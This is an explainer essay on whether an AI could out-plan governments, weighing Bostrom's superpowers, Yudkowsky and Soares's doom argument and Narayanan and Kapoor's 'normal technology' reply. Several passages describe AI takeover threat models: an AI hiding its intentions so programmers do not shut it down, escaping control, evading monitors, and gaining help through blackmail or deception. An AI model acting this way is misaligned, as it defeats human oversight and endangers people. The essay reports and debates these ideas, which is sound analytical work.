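# Superhuman strategic capability: whether an AI could out-plan governments and manipulate economies

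## What "superhuman strategic capability" means

Strategic capability is the ability to reach distant goals in the real world against opposition. People with a lot of it tend to become heads of government, generals or chief executives. An artificial intelligence (AI) system would have superhuman strategic capability if it were better than the people and institutions in its way at foreseeing events, planning, winning cooperation, gaining resources and carrying out plans. The idea comes from research on the risks of advanced AI, and many warnings in that field depend on it. The owners of a system that only answered questions well would still decide what happens next, but they might lose that control if the system could outmanoeuvre a finance ministry.

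How seriously to take those warnings depends partly on what "superhuman" and "capability" mean. "Superhuman" is a comparison, and writers have compared AI with everything from one ordinary adult to the whole of civilization. "Capability" sometimes covers only what an agent knows how to do, and sometimes also includes the money and access it has. Because of these differences, people who agree on all the facts about a system can still disagree about whether it is strategically superhuman.

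### Superintelligence and its six superpowers

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however strong, because it excels at only one thing. The definition leaves open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious.

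Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, numerous or well organized enough to vastly outperform any existing organization or other thinking system. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human and vastly better, surpassing people in quality of thought as much as people surpass chimpanzees or elephants.

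The differences between these forms matter for strategy. A fast mind gains time to think between an opponent's moves, but it still has to wait for elections to be held and ships to arrive. A collective does best on jobs that divide into pieces its workers can finish and check separately. Bostrom suspects that some strategic thinking does not divide that way, because every part of the problem depends on the others and no step can be checked alone. If so, a million competent planners working together would not match one great planner. This is speculation, and Bostrom illustrates it with an example from literature rather than war, arguing that an office full of hack writers could not have written Proust's work.

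None of this shows what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom points out that if we learned a machine had an IQ of 6,455, we still wouldn't know its practical abilities. He therefore lists six strategically important tasks and calls sufficient excellence at any of them a "superpower".

| Superpower | Skills | What it would bring | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving minds | A rise in the system's own intelligence | The rest of civilization combined |
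| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, despite intelligent opposition | Strategic rivals |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Human helpers, changed policies of states and firms | The people it tries to influence |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stolen money and computing power, control of infrastructure | Computer security experts |
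| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Weapons, surveillance, access to space | The rest of civilization combined |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Wealth to buy influence, services and hardware | The rest of civilization combined |

As the last column shows, all six superpowers are relative. Whether a plan or a break-in succeeds depends on the opponent, so no fixed level of skill guarantees either. For research, production and self-improvement, Bostrom requires the system to substantially exceed everyone else combined. For strategizing, manipulation and hacking, he requires only skill that is high compared with that of rivals, targets and defenders. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group on the book, applies the stricter standard to all six, which makes the strategizing superpower sound rarer than it does in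 the book. Bostrom also concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. This follows easily when the agent must exceed the rest of the world combined, but less easily for strategizing, since two systems could each be far better than every human rival and roughly equal to each other.

Under these definitions, a superintelligence is good at strategy because it is good at nearly everything. In an earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) listed planning, strategy and persuasion among the things such a machine would excel at. But a definition cannot show that a system with great talent for mathematics or engineering would also have talent for politics. Bostrom concedes that a system might have some of the superpowers without others, at least for a while. His example is a large collective of human-like minds that has the economic productivity superpower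 but not the strategizing one.

### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI systems that outdo even the most capable human groups at acting strategically in the real world. It criticizes milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" as too broad because they include abilities that do not affect who ends up in control. For example, an AI that cannot turn a Rubik's cube itself could pay or persuade a person to do it.

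The essay treats strategic skill as a loose family of abilities that shifts with circumstances. At present, the author thinks, it includes at least these:

- accurate models and predictions of the world in some broad domain, above all of individual people and groups;
- social skills, among them persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- robust planning and resource acquisition over years, with the fluency to change plans as situations change.

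The author admits that the concept is about as vague as the ones it would replace. It is easier to analyze when divided into five parts, which overlap with the essay's list and Bostrom's table. In a hypothetical case, an AI system acts for a foreign company that wants to control a country's electricity grid, while the government wants to keep it under domestic control.

Foreseeing, in this case, means estimating how the regulator will rule, whether the coalition will survive the winter, and how the courts will decide an appeal. Planning means choosing steps and their order, and preparing a fallback in case the regulator rules against the system's plan. The system also has to win cooperation from legislators, unions and banks. It may do this through persuasion, which means changing minds or conduct through any sort of communication. Persuasion includes manipulation, which works by deceiving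 people or bypassing their judgment. The system has to gain resources such as money, staff, computing power and legal rights. Finally, it has to execute the plan, which includes filing papers on time, supervising contractors, and noticing when promised work hasn't been done.

Execution gets the least attention in the literature. Bostrom's table has no row for it, and the essay touches on it only when discussing delegation and the adjustment of plans. Yet a perfect forecast of a parliamentary vote is of little use to an agent that cannot get anyone to the chamber. The parts of strategic capability can partly substitute for one another, since an AI with money can hire forecasters and one with allies can raise money from them. An AI that is brilliant at one part and mediocre at another could therefore be formidable or harmless, depending on which gaps its allies and budget can fill.

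### Superhuman compared with whom?

The meaning of "superhuman" depends on the comparator, which is the person, team or institution that a system must beat. Bostrom's book alone uses several. It first defines superintelligence by comparing machines with "humans", and a later chapter compares them with the best current human minds. To chart progress, Bostrom uses a "human baseline", the abilities of a representative adult in a developed country with the usual information sources and technical aids, and a much higher "civilization baseline", the combined intellectual ability of all humanity.

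Superhuman strategic capability is a modest claim if it means only that an AI can outperform one expert. A single diplomat or fund manager gets tired, knows a field or two, and can attend only one meeting at a time. Software that beats such a person at a negotiating exercise may be worth a lot of money without weakening anyone's hold on power. The best human team is harder to beat because its members fill gaps in one another's knowledge. The 2025 essay compares AI with a team of this kind, made up of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

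A government opposing an AI has police, tax revenue and the authority to change the rules during the contest, which no team of advisers has, but its judgment may well be worse than theirs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about companies in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on keeping advanced AI in line with human aims. He argues that a company's share price often jumps right after it fires its chief executive because many investors had recognized the mistake for years but could not correct it. Voters and civil servants may likewise recognize a ministry's mistakes without being able to correct them.

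Large organizations are also slow at anything new. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group on Bostrom's book, uses the example of a thief who takes chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can step in as fast as any individual could because the company worked out its procedures for theft months or years before. A government can respond quickly to a familiar threat for the same reason, but its committees have to work out a response to an unfamiliar one, which is slow. So although a government is much harder to overpower than a good team, it is sometimes easier to outwit, and the comparators can't be ranked in a single order.

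Humanity equipped with its own AI tools is the hardest baseline to beat, and the definitions differ on whether to use it. Bostrom fixes both baselines at 2014, so later improvements in people's abilities do not count. The 2025 essay allows the bar to rise as people gain new tools, because human strategic capacity changes anyway. The invention of crowdfunding, for example, made new kinds of coordination possible. A system could therefore surpass everything humanity could do in 2014 and still lose to well-equipped rivals in 2026. The rising baseline is more relevant to who will control events, since a system would have to compete with the rivals of its day, while the fixed baseline is better suited to measuring technical progress.

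### Skill and position

A short argument in the comments under the 2025 essay clears up a second ambiguity. The author had written that humanity will have lost on the day someone creates a strategically superhuman agent with neither goals compatible with human interests nor enforced limits on its capabilities. A commenter replied with the example of a small agent on a laptop that has neither safeguard. Its owner gives it little money, and it achieves little with it. The commenter suggested that humanity would surely not have lost in that case.

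The author answered that the commenter had read "better at strategic action" as "better at strategic reasoning", when the definition concerns what an agent can do in its actual situation. An agent that cannot affect anything outside a simulation has no strategic power, however well it reasons. The agent on the laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act on a par with the most capable human groups. The commenter was not quite satisfied, and replied that even the best groups of people are not all that powerful without resources, though an AI with better-than-human strategy and ten billion dollars "could do a fair bit of damage".

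Both sides had a point, and distinguishing skill from situated capability keeps the two points separate. Skill is what an agent could do with a given set of means. Situated capability is what it can achieve from its actual position, with the access, money and allies it has. Two copies of the same AI model, one on a student's laptop and one managing a sovereign wealth fund, have equal skill but very different situated capability. Closing the fund's accounts would reduce the second copy's situated capability without changing its code.

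A discussion in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* makes much the same distinction. Wealth is outside the agent and intelligence is inside it, so changing the agent's surroundings changes only its wealth. One commenter adds that the distinction can blur, for example when a person's usual sharpness depends on a particular drug. It blurs more with AI. Many systems give better answers when they have more computing power, so hardware is a resource that also improves skill.

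If "strategically superhuman" includes having the resources to rival the strongest human groups, then the warning that such agents are powerful is close to true by definition. That definition doesn't settle how far skill can improve a poor position. The essay's own list includes acquiring resources over years, and the laptop case looks different if the agent can turn a thousand dollars into a million and use the million to gain allies. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could climb that way from very little, whereas the commenter expected an AI strategist to have only a limited edge at first, partly because its human opponents would also be using AI. They disagree about how readily an AI could turn skill into resources and allies.

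### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Nobody can say in detail what a superhuman strategist would do. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell sent it back with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play. For example, anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

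Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that calling someone a superior strategist is a meaningful claim even if we can't predict their moves. He gives the example of a weak chess player watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The weak player would guess the same next move for both men, whichever looks best to a weak player. But because he believes Kasparov is stronger, he can predict that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won, and the result could prove him wrong.

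*Vingean uncertainty* makes this more precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal option. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about each opponent's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue should make you more optimistic, because the lottery has probably landed on a bad move, while a surprising move from Deep Blue should make you more worried.

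This is because Deep Blue plays a move z only if it estimates a higher chance of winning after z than after any alternative, including the move x that you thought best. When you see it play z, you learn that z is better than you believed, or that x is worse.

Yudkowsky generalizes the idea as instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you in some domain if you can never think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. The counterpart for beliefs is epistemic efficiency, which means that you cannot predict the direction of the agent's errors. For example, a superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not be able to predict that its estimate will be ten per cent too high. Short-term prices in heavily traded markets are close to epistemically efficient, since hardly anyone can reliably predict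 which way they are wrong.

Efficiency also depends on who is judging. Yudkowsky judged that an ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as efficient, while a grandmaster with hours to think might still catch it in an error. Stronger players can also mistake good moves for errors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, recounts that professionals thought AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was blundering during its matches. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early, but AlphaGo's objective was to win, which didn't require a large early lead.

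The chess argument applies to politics only if the strategist's goal is known and there is evidence of its skill in politics. Without a known goal, any result could look like part of the plan. On the need for evidence, a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that one can also predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat without predicting when the heating will switch on. The forecast about Kasparov is no more mysterious. His record of beating ordinary masters justifies it, and a newly built strategist would have no such record against governments.

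Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* warns that picturing an agent that always picks the best option doesn't show how much the agent can do. From a lost position, even the best move loses to competent play. Superhuman play is also impossible in some games, such as noughts and crosses, which a careful child can play perfectly. The gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance is called headroom, and nobody knows how much of it there is in diplomacy.

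Efficiency relative to all of humanity would be sufficient for superhuman strategy, but it is probably not necessary. A commenter on Yudkowsky's entry objected that safety problems do not change in kind when a machine becomes smarter in every way. Because government ministries also make mistakes, a system might out-plan one even while making errors that any undergraduate could spot.

### What it would mean to out-plan a government

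The chess case suggests judging a plan by its results more than by how brilliant it looks to experts along the way. An AI system has out-planned a government if the two pursued incompatible outcomes, the government used its normal means to get its own, and the system's outcome came about and lasted. In the electricity grid example, the company controls the grid five years later, although ministers spent those years trying to prevent it.

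The same outcome can have more ordinary causes. The company may have outspent the ministry, the government may have lost interest after an election, or the system may have been lucky. Smugglers and insurgents also beat governments without superhuman planning. A claim of superhuman strategy therefore needs a benchmark as well as an opponent, and the natural one is the best human team in the same position, with the same budget, contacts and starting date. If that team would also have won the grid, the system has shown competence. It has shown more than competence if it usually succeeds where such teams usually fail, though staging enough contests to find out is hard.

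Winning such contests falls far short of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete domination of the world. The holder could be a machine or a project run by people who control one. The advantage depends on the distance to the nearest rival, and Bostrom gives an example of how a short head start might be enough. Suppose an AI project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the system drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach a level far beyond all of humanity. A project with a six-month head start would then reach that final level three months before its follower reached the self-improvement stage.

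A long lead does not guarantee a decisive advantage. By Bostrom's figures, the United States had the fission bomb about 49 months before the Soviet Union, yet it did not come to rule the world. A decisive advantage also does not require much strategic skill, since a single overwhelming weapon might give one to a poor planner. But a system that regularly outmaneuvered government ministries would still lack such an advantage as long as some rival could switch it off, cut off its money or fight it to a standstill.

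## The view that superior intelligence becomes power

An AI on a laptop with no money has little power, however well it reasons. Some writers think a superintelligence in that position would use its skill to quickly get the money, access and allies it lacked. Bostrom defends this view in *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend a more confident version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

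Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods would give a superintelligence aims nobody intended, that it would pursue those aims with resources people need to survive, and that people would lose the resulting conflict. Only the last claim concerns strategic capability, and it could be true even if the machine's aims were harmless. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Kraus (2025) quotes their comparison of humanity in such a conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military.

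### The argument in five steps

Neither book sets the argument out as a list, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals because of how they think.
2. Machines could think far better than humans do.
3. A machine with one very strong skill could use it to gain the others.
4. A planner that foresees resistance avoids provoking it until resistance no longer matters.
5. A machine that starts with little money, access or help therefore need not stay weak.

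In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that humans became dominant through intelligence. Our ancestors had no armor, claws or venom, yet their descendants built nuclear weapons. To people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, Yudkowsky replies that humans had to invent guns, and that they invented money too. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years, while chimpanzees have won none. These examples support a prediction about machines only if humans owe their position to a kind of thinking that a machine could have more of.

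Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no law of physics rules out machines that think far better than people. Switches in a computer chip flip so much faster than neurons fire that a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. But a better mind brings an advantage only where people fall short of the best possible performance, so the argument assumes that the best politicians and generals fall far short of it, as the best human chess players turned out to.

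Bostrom expects some skills to lead to others. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of a system that uses strong AI research skills to build its own social skills. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the idea that some ways of learning are general. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorizes the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map and can find her way to places she has never visited. Yudkowsky and Soares see a similar difference between game-playing programs. Deep Blue could play only chess, but a variant of the method behind AlphaGo broke records at chess and also excelled at Atari games.

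They admit that nobody has a mature theory of generality. Those games also had clear scores and allowed endless practice, whereas nobody can replay a coalition negotiation a million times. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, warns that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it.

The step about resistance is the most specific to strategy. If the system can foresee that a plan would fail once people noticed it, it will choose a plan they won't notice or wait until they can't stop it. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tell people who propose pulling the plug that a smart AI escapes before anyone knows there is a problem. Some events are unpredictable even for a superintelligence, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence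 is not omniscience* replies that a capable system would make plans that don't depend on predicting them. Such plans would protect it from bad luck more than from suspicious overseers. Kraus suggests that cheap AI monitors could continuously review a system's memory, outputs and emails, so the system would have to guess what they would flag while they read everything it writes.

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* Yudkowsky and Soares say that a system without a body could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking, and they point out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts a small real case from the book. A language model called Truth Terminal, which had an account on X, asked for funds to hire a server, and donations from its audience left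 it with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that software can attract money, but these donors gave willingly, and the argument requires a system whose gains grow faster than its opponents can take them away.

### Bostrom's takeover scenario

Bostrom turns this reasoning into a four-phase scenario. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that gets steadily better at improving itself. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Its intelligence then rises explosively, and it may develop the superpowers it still lacks. In the covert preparation phase, it works out a robust long-term plan, hides its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down, and escapes their control if it needs to. The overt implementation phase begins once it is too strong to need secrecy, and it might start by killing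 the people who could oppose it.

Bostrom's scenario depends heavily on the self-improvement phase. His system is far beyond human level by the time it confronts a government, so his scenario doesn't show whether a modest advantage in planning would be enough. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in mental labor. The interviewers concluded that the computing power available for experiments would probably limit progress, but that the extra labor could get significantly more insight out of the same computing power. Five interviews are not enough to determine which effect would be larger.

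Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that fast thinkers must sometimes wait for slower events in the world. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes rather than eighteen minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour.

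People who hold this view expect better thinking to replace many experiments. Physicists waited years for the eclipse observations that tested Einstein's general theory of relativity on new data, but the theory already accounted for the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's did not. An engineer who is unsure which of two theories is right can also build a device that works either way. These examples apply well to weapons and laboratories but less well to politics, because a minister who learns that a rival has predicted a decision can change it.

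Bostrom's conclusion that a superintelligence would get its way also depends on it having no intellectual peers and on humans not having arranged effective safety measures in advance. Kraus doubts that these conditions would hold. In a story by Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI called Sable takes over after its makers do no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible, and adds that by the time a superintelligence exists, there might be billions of other capable AI agents that could oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people could not steer those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side. Kraus answers that imperfect control might still prevent most of them from colluding.

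### Brains, culture and numbers

Bostrom's argument relies heavily on a comparison with other species. He reasons that humans have slightly better mental faculties than other animals, that this let them pass on culture more effectively, and that a much greater intelligence should therefore bring extreme power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to humans as humans do to mice, but Davis asks what happens if the relation is more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

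Culture also complicates the comparison. People 20,000 years ago had roughly the brains we have, but no writing, farming or engines. One commenter on the same summary concludes that intelligence alone does not bring extreme power, and that most of ours comes from knowledge accumulated over generations. Another replies that even Stone Age humans spread across the planet while chimpanzees did not. That is a fair point in favor of intelligence, although those migrants already relied on stone tools, clothing and fire, which people learn to make and use from one another.

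Human dominance thus has at least three causes that are hard to separate: individual intelligence, inherited knowledge and large numbers of people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* that an AI could have all three. A company can run copies of a trained model on as many computers as it has, and they estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. A superintelligence could also use human computers, machines and laboratories, whereas our ancestors started on the savannah with nothing.

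This answer makes the conclusion more plausible but weakens the original analogy. If the AI needs the copies and the laboratories, its intelligence is only part of the explanation for its power. Unlike chimpanzees, which never had a share in human science, the AI's opponents would have the same stock of knowledge as the AI, and they would start with legal control of the laboratories.

Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* observes that people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest, but this is weak evidence that superior intelligence doesn't lead to power. It concerns who wants power more than who could get it, and the gap in intelligence between a clever person and an average one is tiny next to the gap between people and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks remarks like the article's confuse intelligence with book learning, since charisma also comes from the brain.

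### Three meanings of "intelligence"

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on an effective altruism forum, criticizes Bostrom for using "intelligence", the central word of the argument, in three ways: for the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks humans can do, for a single measurable quantity resembling IQ, and for skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

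The critic argues that Bostrom switches between these meanings as the argument requires. Explosive self-improvement is easier to picture if intelligence is one quantity that speeds up its own growth than if it is a collection of separate abilities, each of which might need its own improvements. The superpowers follow easily if a machine can do everything people can do, but a machine that is only good at planning would not automatically be able to do science, hold a conversation or manipulate anyone. The critic concludes that no single meaning makes every part of Bostrom's argument plausible.

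A commenter on the essay answered that a few features of the human mind might account for nearly all our reasoning ability, and that a system could improve several abilities at once even if no single quantity underlay them. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by using "intelligence" to refer to capabilities, whatever processes produce them. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?* they grant that it is hard to rank two sisters when one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but they say it becomes silly to call the sisters equals if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

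That makes the argument work for a machine that fits Bostrom's definition, since it would have the strategic skills from the start. It helps much less with a system that is superb at mathematics and programming but mediocre at judging people. For such a system, the argument depends on whether the strong skills would help it develop the weak ones.

### Plans that nobody can list

Yudkowsky and Soares think no one could know exactly how an AI would defeat a government, though skeptics often ask. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* they repeat Yudkowsky's point about Kasparov using the chess program Stockfish, which is sure to beat them with moves they cannot predict. According to *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also describe an Aztec warrior who could not have made sense of a Spanish gun, a stick that kills whoever it points at. AI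 Frontiers explains that they call the details of a takeover "hard calls" and its outcome an "easy call".

The chess analogy is a good reply to anyone who infers that there is no winning plan because they can't think of one, but it is not evidence that such a plan exists. We expect Stockfish or Kasparov to win because they have records of winning and chess gives both players equal armies. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* also discusses chess engines, and stresses that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent because even overwhelming skill has limits.

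The claim is also hard to refute because it doesn't list the plans an AI would use. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* objects that whenever someone rules out one route to catastrophe, another appears. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) develop this objection most fully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, though they founded an AI company and so have an interest in the outcome. They mainly criticize the prediction that AI systems will have alien motives, but their standard applies equally well to predictions about power. If a theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences and not about the systems that come before them, nobody can test it in time.

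Some true claims would fail that standard for a while. *When is unfalsifiable implies false incorrect* gives the example of people who can get sugar only from fruit. The claim that too much sweet food is unhealthy would seem false to them, and they could not check it. A reply to the complaint about new roads adds that evidence can make a claim more or less probable even when no single observation would refute it. It also recommends a report by Joseph Carlsmith that breaks the argument about power-seeking AI into explicit premises, so that critics can attack them one at a time. These are reasons to keep an open mind about the claim, but they do not justify the confidence of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

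Calculating what a superintelligence could build also makes the claim easier to check. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends exploratory engineering, which means designing future technologies on paper under stated assumptions about the AI available. Its one public example is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labor and found that it could double in size within weeks. Critics can dispute the assumptions behind such a figure, whereas a bare assertion that the machine would find a way gives them no assumptions to dispute.

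### Findings that would weaken the view

Yudkowsky and Soares expect little warning. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they argue that primate brains crossed a critical threshold that would not have been obvious from outside, and that nobody knows whether AI will cross one too. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a long period in which AI is in a position like Microsoft's, hard to shut off but unable to easily take over the world. If they are right, people will be able to see how much power each increase in intelligence brings, but if there is a hidden threshold, tests on weaker systems could be badly misleading.

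Even so, evidence from systems well short of superintelligence bears on the argument. It would look weaker if better models achieved little more against competent opponents than worse models with the same money and access. It would also look weaker if weak monitors kept catching much stronger systems that tried to hide their plans, or if AI research sped up only slightly once machines did most of it.

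The view would also be weakened if AI systems regularly lost their early gains once people reacted. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* expects this to happen to an AI that becomes too good at trading shares, and predicts that the world would permanently close its stock markets rather than let a single trader dominate them.

The easiest implication to check now is that great skill in one field leads to skill in others. When the story of Sable begins, the system can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Suppose real systems become that strong in mathematics but are no better than good human teams at forecasting, negotiating and carrying out long plans. If that remains true as their mathematics improves further, the claim that one skill leads to the others will be doubtful.

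## The view that power comes from tools and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that AI systems would end up with the power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Both transformed economies, but people and organizations took decades to adapt to them and stayed in charge. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread only as fast as people can build products around it and reorganize their work, which leaves time to keep it under control without drastic measures.

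Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a worldview and the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. They also set military AI aside because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This leaves a large gap on whether an AI could out-plan a government, since armed forces are where states plan hardest against opponents.

### Capability and power

While Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with intelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor begin with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Their main evidence is that human power has grown enormously while human brains have hardly changed, which also complicates Bostrom's comparison with other species. They credit this growth to technology and large-scale organization, and write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

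They also conclude from this history that if people grow more powerful by taking up tools, and AI is a tool, then better AI makes people more powerful too. So they compare AI with people who have AI of their own, the hardest comparison for it to win. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post by the blogger oliviahelens, objects that this is true by construction, since every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in "people using AI". The history of chess suggests a way to test the claim. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one program, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest program alone. According to the post, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. The test is to remove the person from the team and see whether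 the results get worse. If they don't, the person's judgment adds nothing, and the team differs from the program alone only in who has the authority to stop it. That difference still matters, but it comes from law and access.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nobody can measure the intelligence of different species on a single scale. Scott Alexander replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He makes much the same argument that Yudkowsky and Soares made with their two sisters, but borrows a joke from a 2017 paper that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human. It may be hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. The joke is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't address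 the separate claim that power depends on much besides intelligence.

### Why chess may be a bad guide

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines beat people at chess because the game rewards long chains of calculation at high speed, which most real tasks don't. For tasks that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole system.

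Many other tasks have high irreducible error, error that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random or the needed information does not exist. For example, an election may be decided by a scandal that hasn't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the limit in many such tasks, which would leave a machine little room to do better. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan compares these tasks to predicting the exact weather a year ahead, which chaos theory rules out for any intelligence.

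Speed alone does not explain what machines do better. oliviahelens points out that human methods for predicting protein structure had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90, and that AI systems now prove theorems that had occupied mathematicians for years. People were not near an irreducible limit in either field. But a laboratory can measure a protein's structure and a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody can check a plan for splitting a coalition government that way before trying it.

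Games also allow endless practice. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of practice and improvement, because developers had to expand road tests slowly to avoid crashes. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It attributes the delay to how much data the machines needed, and suggests that future systems may need less. This is a good answer about driving, but it is weaker for strategy, where a planner may have to predict how a particular minister will behave in a currency crisis when that minister has never faced one.

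### The two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor derive two predictions from this argument. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially if those teams have simple automated tools. The second is that the same is true of "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

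Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a study of dangerous capabilities in which some participants only reported whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, while others could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People give to charity voluntarily, so these tests provide little evidence about whether an AI could persuade an official to act against their own interests by committing treason.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that both predictions need sharpening. It isn't clear how much allowance to make for small and familiar human weaknesses, such as poor calibration (the events a forecaster calls 70 percent likely might happen only 60 percent of the time) or a persuader's limited patience. They also don't put a number on "meaningfully." If a machine won people over only because it never tired of arguing, they might not count that as a refutation, even though those people would be just as persuaded.

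The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Teams of superforecasters did better still, and so did teams with software. Alexander concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not have much room left for improvement.

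Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that irreducible error can change over time, and that better polling, for instance, lowers it. They don't see human forecasters' continued improvement through training and tools as an objection, because it is their own thesis. They argued that huge amounts of computation help little in forecasting, unlike in chess, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get nearly all the accuracy available.

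This makes the position more coherent but the first prediction harder to test. In the original wording, the human team has "simple automated tools", while the newsletter also counts what people learn from AI research on forecasting as part of their ability. If the team may consult the model it is competing against, it should rarely lose by much, so a fair contest has to set in advance how much AI the humans can use.

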